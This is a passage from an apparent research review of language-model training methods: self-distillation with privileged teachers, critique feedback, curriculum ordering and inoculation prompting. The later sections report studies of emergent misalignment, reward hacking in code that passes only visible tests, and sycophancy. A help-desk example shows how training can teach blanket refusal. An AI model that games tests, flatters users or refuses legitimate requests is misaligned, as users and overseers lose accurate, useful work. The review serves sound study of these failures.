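Adhinarta and colleagues also examined a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution to a mathematics problem. The original version turns thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student, so the teacher's predictions resemble the long reasoning that some models write before answering.

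The researchers varied the two differences separately. In one condition, the teacher got the solution to a different problem. This is the shuffled control that a fair test of a teaching practice needs. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on three mathematics competitions with thinking off. The table shows its average after training.

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher thinking | Teacher not thinking |
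|---|---|---|
| For the same problem | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| For a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |

Giving the teacher a correct solution helped no more than giving it an irrelevant one, and giving it no solution worked best. The student had learned to think at length in a mode where it normally doesn't. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the teacher's predictions on a sample attempt were nearly the same with and without the solution.

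Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found much the same with three Qwen3 models. After training with a teacher in thinking mode, the models averaged 56.2% if the teacher had the full solution and 55.4% if it had none. When both student and teacher used thinking mode, training lowered the average from 53.5% to 50.7%.

This finding applies to reference solutions in mathematics. In the programming experiments, changing the feedback changed the results considerably, at least on the training problems.

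### Whether the update points towards higher reward

A model that does better with feedback might seem a safe one to imitate. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this assumption by looking at the direction of the update itself. If $J$ is the expected reward on unseen problems and $g$ is the direction of a small update of size $\eta$, then

$$J(\theta+\eta g)-J(\theta)\approx\eta\,\nabla J(\theta)\cdot g$$

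The update helps on unseen problems if $g$ points in roughly the same direction as $\nabla J$. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for unrelated ones, to +1 for identical ones. The researchers estimated $\nabla J$ by running standard RL on the unseen programming problems, then compared this estimate with each method's update on the training problems.

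For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.121 for standard RL and −0.167 for self-distillation. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the values were +0.422 and +0.062. The difference for Qwen3-14B was within the margin of error. In mathematics, the updates from all 24 variants of OPSD on Qwen3 models pointed away from higher reward. The self-distillation updates hardly varied between runs, so random noise does not explain their direction.

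However, the direct comparison on unseen problems is stronger evidence than this test, which describes only a small first step and predicts the final results poorly. Ordinary SFT on mathematics solutions also had a negative similarity for Qwen3-8B (−0.075), yet it raised the model's accuracy without thinking from 19.3% to 50.0%. Olmo had a slightly positive similarity but lost the most on unseen programming problems.

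The direction can be wrong even when the teacher is better. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, using a choice among an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. Suppose the student chooses them 5%, 80% and 15% of the time, and the teacher 60%, 1% and 39%. The teacher's average reward is 0.605 and the student's is 0.45.

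The student and teacher disagree most about the mediocre answer, so a small step towards the teacher mostly takes probability away from it. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer, which the student already chose more often than the excellent one. An idealised step a tenth of the way to the teacher changes the student's choices to about 9%, 69% and 22%, and its reward falls to 0.43. Copying the teacher completely would raise the student's reward, but real training stops well short of that.

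Agrawal and colleagues propose a different loss that rewards the student for giving high probability to what the teacher would write. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small step towards a better teacher with this loss raises the student's reward.

### Lost expressions of doubt

A teacher that can see the answer has no reason to hesitate, and Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that students copy its confidence without the knowledge behind it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time. Without the solution, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" 182 times. With a full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words 9 times.

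The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 answers of each kind. The copy trained on answers written alone scored 51.0% on the 2024 AIME, close to its original 54.8%. The copy trained on answers written with the solution in view scored 20.2%. Every answer in both sets was correct, so wrong answers can't explain the difference.

With the token-by-token method, the same model's AIME score fell by about 40%, while standard RL raised it slightly. The drop was smaller when the solution in the teacher's prompt contained only the final write-up, without the long reasoning.

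Kim and colleagues tested whether losing these words was a cause by running standard RL with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Answers got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of expressing uncertainty. Models often write "check" or "alternatively" when they start to find and fix a mistake, so the penalty may have discouraged checking too.

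Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, provide a cleaner comparison of teachers with and without the solution. An 8-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on mathematics competitions from 37.2% to 39.2% when both saw only the question. When the same teacher also saw the solution, the student's score fell to 35.0%. Self-distillation with full solutions lowered the scores of all five thinking models they tested by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

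The trained models did about as well as before training, or better, when they were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, because they reached an answer sooner. When they had about 38,000 tokens available, they used fewer of them than before and lost much of the benefit of thinking longer.

Short answers can work when the training problems closely resemble the test. According to Kim and colleagues, the chemistry questions on which Hübotter and colleagues reported large gains come in only six types. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, the self-distilled model quickly did well on them with much shorter answers. With 512 problems, it began to fall behind the model trained with standard RL, even in training.

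### Criticism that follows the learner's own steps

A teacher can give a pupil the answer sheet and let them work out where their solution went wrong, or mark the first wrong line for them. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared these two kinds of help. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and a 32-billion-parameter critic could see both the student's solution and the reference solution. The critic copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and continued in the student's notation.

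| Training | Average accuracy over 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| Standard RL | 19.72% |
| Self-distillation with the reference solution | 30.56% |
| Self-distillation with the aligned critique | 35.83% |

The aligned critique beat the reference solution by 5.27 points, and Kara and Ersoy's plots of per-token credit suggest why. With the reference solution in its prompt, the teacher lowered the probability of almost every token, even in a correct attempt, because the reference used different wording or a different method. With the aligned critique, it supported the correct steps and lowered the probability of the tokens around the error.

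Small changes in the critique could undo this. If the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the mistake. If the critic called a step correct without repeating it, the teacher drifted towards other wordings and penalised the step anyway.

The evidence is thin, however. The 5.27-point difference amounts to 19 of 360 answers to 30 problems. The researchers also tested each method on these problems at several points in training and reported its best score. The student had thinking mode off and the teacher had it on, which can raise scores even without useful feedback. This might explain much of the gain over standard RL, but not the difference between the two kinds of feedback, since both used the same setup.

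Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, measured whether the teacher reacts to mistakes. They had language models mark the errors in wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. They then compared the teacher's reaction just after the first error with its reaction in correct passages of the same solution, and subtracted the effect of a reference or critique taken from a different problem.

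The table shows the range of results for Qwen3-1.7B across three sets of problems, in standard deviations. Useful feedback should change the teacher's predictions more at the error (a positive number in the first column) and make the student's mistaken text less likely (a negative number in the second).

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Change in predictions at the error | Change in probability of the mistaken text |
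|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B's own critique | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |

Both critics had the same reference solution as the teacher. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes reasoning, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while assigning probabilities to a finished solution. The results with the student's own critiques support this only weakly, and most of the effect depended on a much stronger critic.

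Each critique quoted the faulty sentence and explained why it was wrong. On the logic puzzles, the full critique shifted the mistaken text by −0.62, the explanation alone by −0.47, and the quotation alone by −0.16. Most of the correction therefore came from explaining the mistake rather than pointing it out.

### Whether better feedback solves these problems

A reference solution does little to show the teacher where a mistake is, a problem that aligned critiques address. They may also help preserve the student's habit of reconsidering, which full solutions suppressed in Kim and colleagues' experiments. After an error in a logic puzzle, the teacher's most likely next token was a word that would prompt the student to reconsider, such as "Wait" or "But", at 23.9% of the positions examined when the teacher was given GPT-5.2's critique, compared with 4.9% when it was given the reference solution.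 But Kara and Ersoy limited their student's answers to about 2,000 tokens, so their training results don't show whether aligned critiques protect long reasoning.

There is less evidence on the failure to generalise to new problems. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with critiques on 320 puzzles for 100 steps. Its accuracy on other kinds of problems was higher than after standard RL or training with reference solutions. The student's own critiques produced most of the gain that a stronger critic's did. Adhinarta and colleagues didn't train with critiques of this kind, so their results don't rule out a similar benefit in programming. A fair test would separate training and test problems as they did, train with the student's own critiques, and use critiques written for other attempts as a control.

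### From reasoning to conduct

All the token-by-token results above come from mathematics, programming, science, tool use or puzzles. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether their method can improve alignment in open-ended writing. Song and colleagues' story-writing results come closest to answering this, and their model also improved from 5.71 to 6.71 out of 10 on a broader writing test, but those scores measure writing quality, not whether the model behaves well. Adhinarta and colleagues acknowledge that self-distillation also has uses where no program can check the answer, and cite *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* by Buening and colleagues.

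OpenAI and Anthropic have already used a simpler form of self-distillation to train conduct, OpenAI in deliberative alignment and Anthropic in its honeypot experiments. The text they put in the prompt and later removed was a policy or general instruction given before the model responded, not criticism of something it had done.

Criticism of conduct could create the same problem as a reference solution in mathematics. Suppose the help desk model gives a customer's spouse access to the customer's email account, and a supervisor comments that the customer had not agreed. With that comment in its prompt, the model would confidently refuse, and training would move its response without the comment towards refusal. But when the model answered the spouse, it didn't know whether the customer had agreed, and it should have asked. The update could teach it to refuse such requests without asking, even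 when the account's owner has consented.

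## The order and grouping of exercises

Critiques, reasons and worked solutions change the text of a lesson, but a teacher also decides which exercises to set, when to set them and which to group together. Developers call a deliberate ordering of training examples a curriculum, and it usually runs from easy to hard.

In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a small neural network learned a simplified English grammar only if it started with simple sentences or a limited memory. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised the term "curriculum learning" in 2009. Its appeal comes from human teaching, where pupils usually master the parts of a problem before they combine them. Later results have been mixed, partly because "curriculum" covers several practices that work in different ways.

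### Four things a trainer can change

Suppose a help desk has records of a thousand past requests and uses them to train a new employee. The trainer could:

- put all thousand requests in order of difficulty, from forgotten passwords to disputes over a dead customer's account;
- discard the requests that teach little and use the rest in any order;
- keep choosing requests that the trainee gets right about half the time;
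- group similar requests, so that Monday is for email accounts and Tuesday for payslips.

Ordering examples, selecting them, matching their difficulty to the learner and grouping them are easy to confuse because most schedules do several of these at once. A run that starts with easy texts and stops early has also selected the easy texts. Sorting documents by vocabulary also groups them, because it tends to put computer code in one place and news in another. To test order alone, an experimenter has to keep the examples and the number of updates fixed, then compare sorted data with shuffled data.

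### Sorting a fixed set of problems

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, using synthetic deduction problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one type, a chain of people give each other objects or compare how many they have, and the difficulty is the number of steps needed to work out what the last person owns. Another type asks for the sum of several quantities, and a third is the puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. They trained models on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones, which for the chains meant training on one to five steps and testing on six to 18.

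They compared five schedules, each with the same number of gradient updates:

1. draw problems at random from all the training levels;
2. train on one level at a time, easiest first;
3. train on one level at a time, hardest first;
4. start with the easiest level and keep adding harder ones;
5. start with the hardest level and keep adding easier ones.

The table shows accuracy on the hardest test problems after RL, with training problems given either in random order or one difficulty level at a time, starting with the easiest.

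| Model | Test problems | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chains of 11 or more steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chains of 11 or more steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Chains of 11 or more steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sums of 16 or more quantities | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sums of 16 or more quantities | 10% | 87% | 85% |
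| Qwen3-0.6B | Sums of 16 or more quantities | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training helped a lot, but the order of the problems hardly mattered. The other schedules did no better, and the result was the same for SFT, for the logic puzzles and for models with up to 9 billion parameters. Even the length of the models' answers was nearly the same under every schedule. Some schedules repeated the easiest or hardest problems more than others did, and that made no consistent difference either. However, Mordig and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the models learned or try a schedule that adapted to a model's progress.

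Results on real mathematics problems are less clear-cut. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 problems, sorted by several measures of difficulty. Some measures described the problem, such as the number of steps in its solution, and others described the model, such as its confidence in its answers. The table shows accuracy on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH) after training on problems sorted by number of steps.

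| Model | Test | Shuffled | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

On the easier test, all three models did best when they started with the hard problems. On the harder test, MATH, two did best when they started with the easy ones, and Mistral did better with shuffled data than with any of the eight sorted versions. Jia and colleagues conclude that no ordering is best in every case, but they also write that sorting by problem difficulty consistently beats shuffling, which Mistral's MATH scores contradict.

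Chance could account for much of the variation. Each test had 512 problems, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about four points. Llama's gain of 8.4 points on GSM8K is larger than that, but with 120 comparisons to shuffled data for the problem-difficulty measures alone, an occasional large difference could be luck.

Jia and colleagues also trained models on only the easy, medium or hard third of the problems, in shuffled order. The effects varied with the difficulty of the test, so the choice of problems mattered even when their order was random.

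A third SFT experiment suggests why the best schedule varies. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) compared three schedules for training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sudoku, synthetic arithmetic problems and programming: strict easy-to-hard order, random order, and a mixture in which half of the examples at each stage came from the current difficulty level and half from all levels.

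| Task | Easy to hard | Mixture | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Arithmetic | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Ding and Ye looked at what training on one level does to the others. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the loss on levels $i$ and $j$, a small update of size $\eta$ on level $j$ changes the loss on level $i$ by about $-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j$. They divide this by the effect of training on level $i$ directly:

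$$\mathrm{Re}(i,j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{g_i\cdot g_i}$$

A value of 1 means practice on level $j$ helps with level $i$ as much as practice on level $i$ itself. A value of 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it does harm. In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles kept improving the model on the easy ones, so training could safely end with only hard puzzles. In arithmetic and programming, this transfer was much weaker, and a model that moved on to hard problems stopped getting the practice it needed on easy ones. The measure doesn't fully explain which schedule works best, because transfer was weak in both of these tasks, yet the mixture was best in one and random order in the other. A schedule that used the measure to set how much old material to repeat beat all three fixed schedules on every task, though by only 1.2 points in programming.

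### Order in pretraining

Order could matter more in pretraining, where a model usually sees each text only once. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models on web text, most of them with 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of data. They sorted the texts by measures such as length, ease of reading and variety of vocabulary. A model trained on texts sorted from the least varied vocabulary to the most needed 17.9% fewer steps to match the best score of a model trained on shuffled text. Other successful combinations of measure and schedule reduced the number of steps by up to 45%.

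The advantage of strict sorting mostly shrank by the end of training, as the shuffled model caught up. More of the advantage remained when sorting served as a warm-up. After another 10 billion tokens of shuffled text, models that had started with sorted text scored up to 3.5% higher than one trained on shuffled text throughout.

Selection could explain some of the gain in these runs, since models often reached their best score before seeing the strangest texts, which came last. To check this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the texts a model had seen up to its best score and trained a new model on them. The new model beat one trained on a random sample of texts, so selection explains part of the gain. But it did worse than the model that had seen the same texts in order, which is the best evidence that order by itself can help a language model.

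The benefit may depend on a model being small or early in its training. For *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the same texts by how common their words were, by the age at which people learn those words, or by the variety of verbs. All the orders led the models through the same sequence of learning phases. In models with up to 70 million parameters, random order made the gradients noisier. In models with up to 160 million, it also made the output layer deteriorate late in training, at about the time the loss started rising again. These differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters and stayed small at 1 billion.

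Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question by about nine points on average, but sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb order removed much of its advantage in accuracy. Sorting also regrouped the texts by source. The frequency order, for example, put more programming sites early, medical abstracts in the middle and general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of this regrouping.

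In a study of pretraining on small amounts of text, the benefit of sorting documents may have come from grouping similar ones. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, scored each document by how closely its gradient resembled the average gradient of all the documents, so typical documents scored high and odd ones low. Sorting by this score usually beat random order. But neither ascending nor descending order was consistently better, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from progressing from easy to hard. The researchers suggest that sorting helped by putting similar documents in the same batch, the set of examples that contributes to a single update.

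Their largest gain, 12.4 points, came from a version that dropped half of the documents in each pass and shuffled the rest, so it is evidence for selecting documents rather than ordering them. Schedules that moved through the data in stages, as a child might, did worse overall than those that went through all of it in each pass. But one staged schedule, which started with speech addressed to children and ended with books, gained 11.8 points over random order for one model on one dataset.

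### Problems the learner can sometimes solve

In SFT, every example comes with a target, so a hard problem produces a gradient as readily as an easy one. In standard RL, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts earn the same reward. If it makes $N$ attempts and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that the group gives any signal is

$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

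For $N=8$, this gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the group gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Problems that a model solves half the time give a signal about 13 times as often as problems it solves once in a hundred attempts. A teacher who picks problems at the right level therefore avoids a lot of wasted work, even if the order of the problems has no other effect.

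Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, worked out how large this effect can be for a very simple learner that must aim at a target. If the reward always depends on how far the learner missed by, the time to learn grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. If the reward is close to zero except near the target, the time grows roughly as

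$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target. Moving the start from four widths away to six multiplies the learning time by roughly 9,000. With the informative reward, the same change adds about a tenth, if the learner has to get within a tenth of a width. When acting also costs effort, a learner that hardly ever sees a reward may settle on doing nothing. Curricula made only a marginal difference with informative rewards, but with rare ones they could decide whether the learner learned at all.

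Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, give a condition for when a curriculum saves attempts. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before RL, $\pi_L$ a model that has mastered the hard task, and $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{L-1}$ models that have mastered the stages in between. If $N(\pi'\mid\pi)$ is the number of samples needed to get from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the curriculum is cheaper exactly when

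$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}N(\pi_\ell\mid\pi_{\ell-1})<N(\pi_L\mid\pi_0)$$

This is true almost by definition, but a more useful result concerns stages that divide the difficulty evenly. If direct training needs $C^L$ samples and each of the $L$ stages needs only $C$, the whole curriculum needs $LC$. Suppose a solution has six steps and the model guesses among ten options at each step. It would need about a million attempts to get all six right once. If it learns one step at a time, it needs about ten attempts to find each new step, or 60 in total. Bu and colleagues prove that RL can achieve this kind of reduction with a simplified transformer, provided that the model starts by choosing about evenly among the options. The stages can be shorter problems, or the full problem with fewer and fewer hints.

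A curriculum can fail if one of its stages doesn't reduce the training needed for the next. The odd-one-out agents, for example, gained little from exercises in picking objects with a named property.

This theory is consistent with the finding that easy-to-hard order made no difference to deduction. Bu and colleagues compare a curriculum with training on the hard task alone, whereas Mordig and colleagues compare it with a random mixture that already contains easy problems. A model trained on the mixture can learn from the easy problems first because the hard ones give no signal yet. Bu and colleagues cite an analysis of another task in which including enough short problems made learning fast, while training only on long ones left almost no gradient.

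Llama-3.2-1B could also solve many of the problems in the deduction experiment before training, including 95% of the one-step chains and 39% of the five-step chains. With eight attempts per problem, between a third and nearly all of the groups of attempts would give a signal, depending on the level. Even on sums of ten quantities, the hardest problems in training, the model succeeded 4% of the time, enough for 28% of groups to give a signal. A model that always failed on most of its training problems would have more to gain from a curriculum.

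A developer can also give the model help on such problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compared ordinary RL with three schedules that varied how much teacher guidance the model received on each problem. By step 1,200, all four methods had reached similar scores on new problems attempted without guidance, but the three schedules got there sooner.

RL curricula can also do harm. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 107 million parameters on invented stories about people who own and exchange objects, then trained it by RL on 220,000 harder problems. They made problems harder by adding reasoning steps or distracting events. Mixing all difficulty levels worked better than going from easy to hard in three blocks, and three blocks worked better than six. The curricula improved performance on the hardest problems but reduced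 it elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each new block overwrites some of what the model learned from earlier blocks, and that the model then uses part of its training to adjust to the change.

### One task at a time

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train only on a new one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because all tasks share the same weights, and the loss for the new task doesn't penalize changes to the weights that the old task needs.

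People cope far better than neural networks do with learning tasks in sequence, and sometimes learn better that way. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people learned which trees would grow in two gardens. A tree's success depended on how many leaves it had in one garden and how many branches it had in the other. Some participants practised one garden for a long block and then the other, while the rest switched between them at random. Everyone was then tested on both gardens mixed together. Those who had practised in blocks did better, even though the test was more like the mixed practice.

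A plain network trained by gradient descent on a simplified version did the opposite. It learned both tasks perfectly with mixed practice. After blocked practice, it had learned the second task but treated the first as if it were the second, even though its input always showed which task applied. That signal never changed within a block, so the network could ignore it without increasing the loss, which is also why the Sokoban models ignored their instructions.

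Flesch and colleagues had to add two mechanisms to gradient descent to reproduce the human results. One carried task signals over from recent trials into the current one, which caused confusion when the tasks kept switching. The other strengthened the connections between each task signal and the parts of the network that were useful for that task, which preserved what the network had learned about the first task during the second block.

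People sometimes learn better when they mix tasks than when they practise one task at a time. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews evidence that varied practice helps people learn sports, foreign languages, mathematical concepts and the styles of painters. It also describes a theory that the brain replays old experiences while it learns new ones, and so mixes tasks internally even when a person encounters them one at a time. Developers have copied this replay by storing earlier examples and repeating them during training.

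### Grouping in the prompt and mixing in the weights

*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) offers an explanation for why people benefit from grouped examples in some tasks and mixed examples in others. In this account, grouped examples help a learner infer a rule by comparing them, while mixed examples help a learner that adjusts slowly through trial and error. Language models can infer rules through in-context learning and adjust slowly through in-weights learning.

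They tested this with a task of sorting items into two categories. The items varied in two features, similar to the length and angle of a line. In the simple version, one feature determined the category. In the rotated version, the category depended on a combination of both features, a rule that is hard to put into words. The network saw 32 examples, either one category at a time or mixed, and then had to classify the other 32 items.

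A network that could learn only through its weights did better with mixed examples in both the simple and rotated versions. When the examples were grouped in blocks, it forgot the first category while it trained on the second. The researchers then trained another network on many similar tasks until it could learn a new one from examples in its input. With its weights frozen, this network did better with blocks, and it learned the simple version much more easily than the rotated one.

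When both kinds of learning operated in this second network, the type of rule determined which order worked better. In the simple version with blocks, the network inferred the rule from its input almost immediately. It then made few errors, so the gradients were small and its weights hardly changed. In the rotated version, it couldn't infer the rule, so its errors caused large changes to its weights, and blocked practice again led to forgetting. People in an earlier study had shown the same pattern, doing better with blocks when there was a simple rule and with mixing when there wasn't.

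The network learned better from blocked examples in its input partly because the tasks used to prepare it had come in blocks. But Russin and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no such preparation. They gave each model nine examples that matched coloured animals to positions on a grid, where, for instance, the colour gave the column and the animal gave the row, and then asked it to place the 16 combinations it hadn't seen. Both models did better when the prompt gave all the examples with one colour and then all those with one animal, or the reverse, than when the nine were shuffled. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to work this way from ordinary writing, which tends to keep related points together. They didn't fine-tune the language models on the task, so their evidence that mixing examples helps when training changes the weights comes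 only from small networks. The RL results of Zhu and colleagues, from a somewhat larger model, also suggest that mixing helps.

This limits how far a teacher's habit of grouping exercises can carry over to gradient descent. Grouping helps a pupil who remembers the last exercise while working on the next. During training, a model can compare examples directly only if they are in the same context. After an update, earlier examples affect how the model handles later ones only through the weights. A developer could keep some of the benefit by putting several related cases into one training document and shuffling the documents. A developer could also adapt the fix that worked for the celebrity reversals, by having the model compare grouped cases in its prompt and write down the rules it finds, then training it on those rules in mixed order. None of these experiments tried either approach.

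Mixing also matters for lessons about conduct. If the help desk model first trains on a thousand refusals and then on a thousand requests that it should grant, it can lower its loss by always refusing in the first block and always agreeing in the second, without ever checking whether the account's owner has consented. When refusals and approvals are mixed at random, a model that ignores consent will keep making errors, because consent is what distinguishes the two.

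A developer who still wants to introduce criteria one at a time can keep the earlier ones in the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does this for open-ended tasks with no answer key. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, and a new criterion is added at regular intervals during training. The newest criterion gets half of the weight in the reward and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so the model still loses reward if it forgets an earlier criterion.

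## Telling the learner what an exercise is for

An actor who plays a villain doesn't conclude that the director wants villainous behavior offstage, because the role explains it. A trainer can try something similar with a model by stating in the prompt why a training example looks the way it does.

Suppose the help desk's most accurate replies all come from an employee who was rude to everyone. A model trained on them would learn both the accuracy and the rudeness. In inoculation prompting, the company adds the instruction "Be rude to the customer" to every training prompt, leaves the replies unchanged, and drops the instruction after training. With $s$ as the instruction, the training loss is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$ instead of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, but customers get answers from $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the method works, the model keeps the accuracy and loses most of the rudeness.

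### Spanish in capital letters

Two teams published the method in October 2025 and agreed on a common name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When they trained it without an added instruction, the model also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise, it answered in Spanish in normal type, although neither combination had appeared in the training data.

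The researchers then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave much more widely. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving dangerous medical advice. They used three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit the way they are graded, and odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour in all three cases, although the models kept the narrow habits.

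The content of the instruction mattered. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for three 6.9-billion-parameter models. A strong instruction cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that asked for the trait worked better than placebo instructions.

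### Four datasets with a fault

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), also checked whether models still learned the skill the data were supposed to teach.

| Model | Skill | Fault in the data | Example of a training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Python programming | Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that fails on all other inputs |
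| Llama 3 8B | Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | Reviews about ambiance are more positive |
| Gemma 2B | Greatest common divisors | Always agreeing with the user | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
| Qwen2-7B | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Abuse | Write a very mean reply |

In each experiment, most or all of the instructions that accurately described the fault reduced it, and the models largely kept the skill. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, did much worse. In programming, two of the four instructions led the model to produce correct solutions more often than before training, even though every training example cheated. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned Python syntax and instruction-following from those examples.

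Small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced unwarranted agreement far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* questions even the successes on this task. A useful assistant should correct a user's false claim, but inoculated models rarely did so on a rebuilt version of the test.

### Why asking for a fault can keep it out

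Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.02 to 0.9, the update's push towards that word falls from 0.98 to 0.1. The capitals are still unexpected, so a larger share of the update goes towards learning them.

This may also explain why the warnings in *Negation Neglect* had so little effect, since they didn't help the model predict the text of the false stories.

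Wichers and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the model shows a trait before training, $T_1$ how strongly it shows the trait afterwards, and $T^*$ the level in the training data. If training brings the model to $T^*$ when the instruction is present, then

$$T_1(\text{no instruction})-T_0(\text{no instruction})=k\,\big(T^*-T_0(s)\big)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the help desk model scores 20 out of 100 for rudeness, the employee's replies score 60, and $k$ is 1. Ordinary training raises the model to 60. If "Be rude" already brings it to 55, training adds only 5 points and the model ends at 25. If the instruction brings it to 70, the method overshoots and the model ends at 10, more polite than it began.

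To test the formula, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brief responses, the model learned almost none of the brevity but almost as much playfulness as it would have without the request. But when the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to sound empathetic too, so the instruction unintentionally accounted for empathy as well. Across eight traits and four combinations of data and instruction, $k$ was close to 1. They also saw one case of overshooting.

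The formula implies that developers can choose an instruction by checking how strongly it brings out the fault before training. In four of five cases, that strength correlated with how well the instruction worked, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was Qwen2-7B on the programming task. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards, which the formula can't explain.

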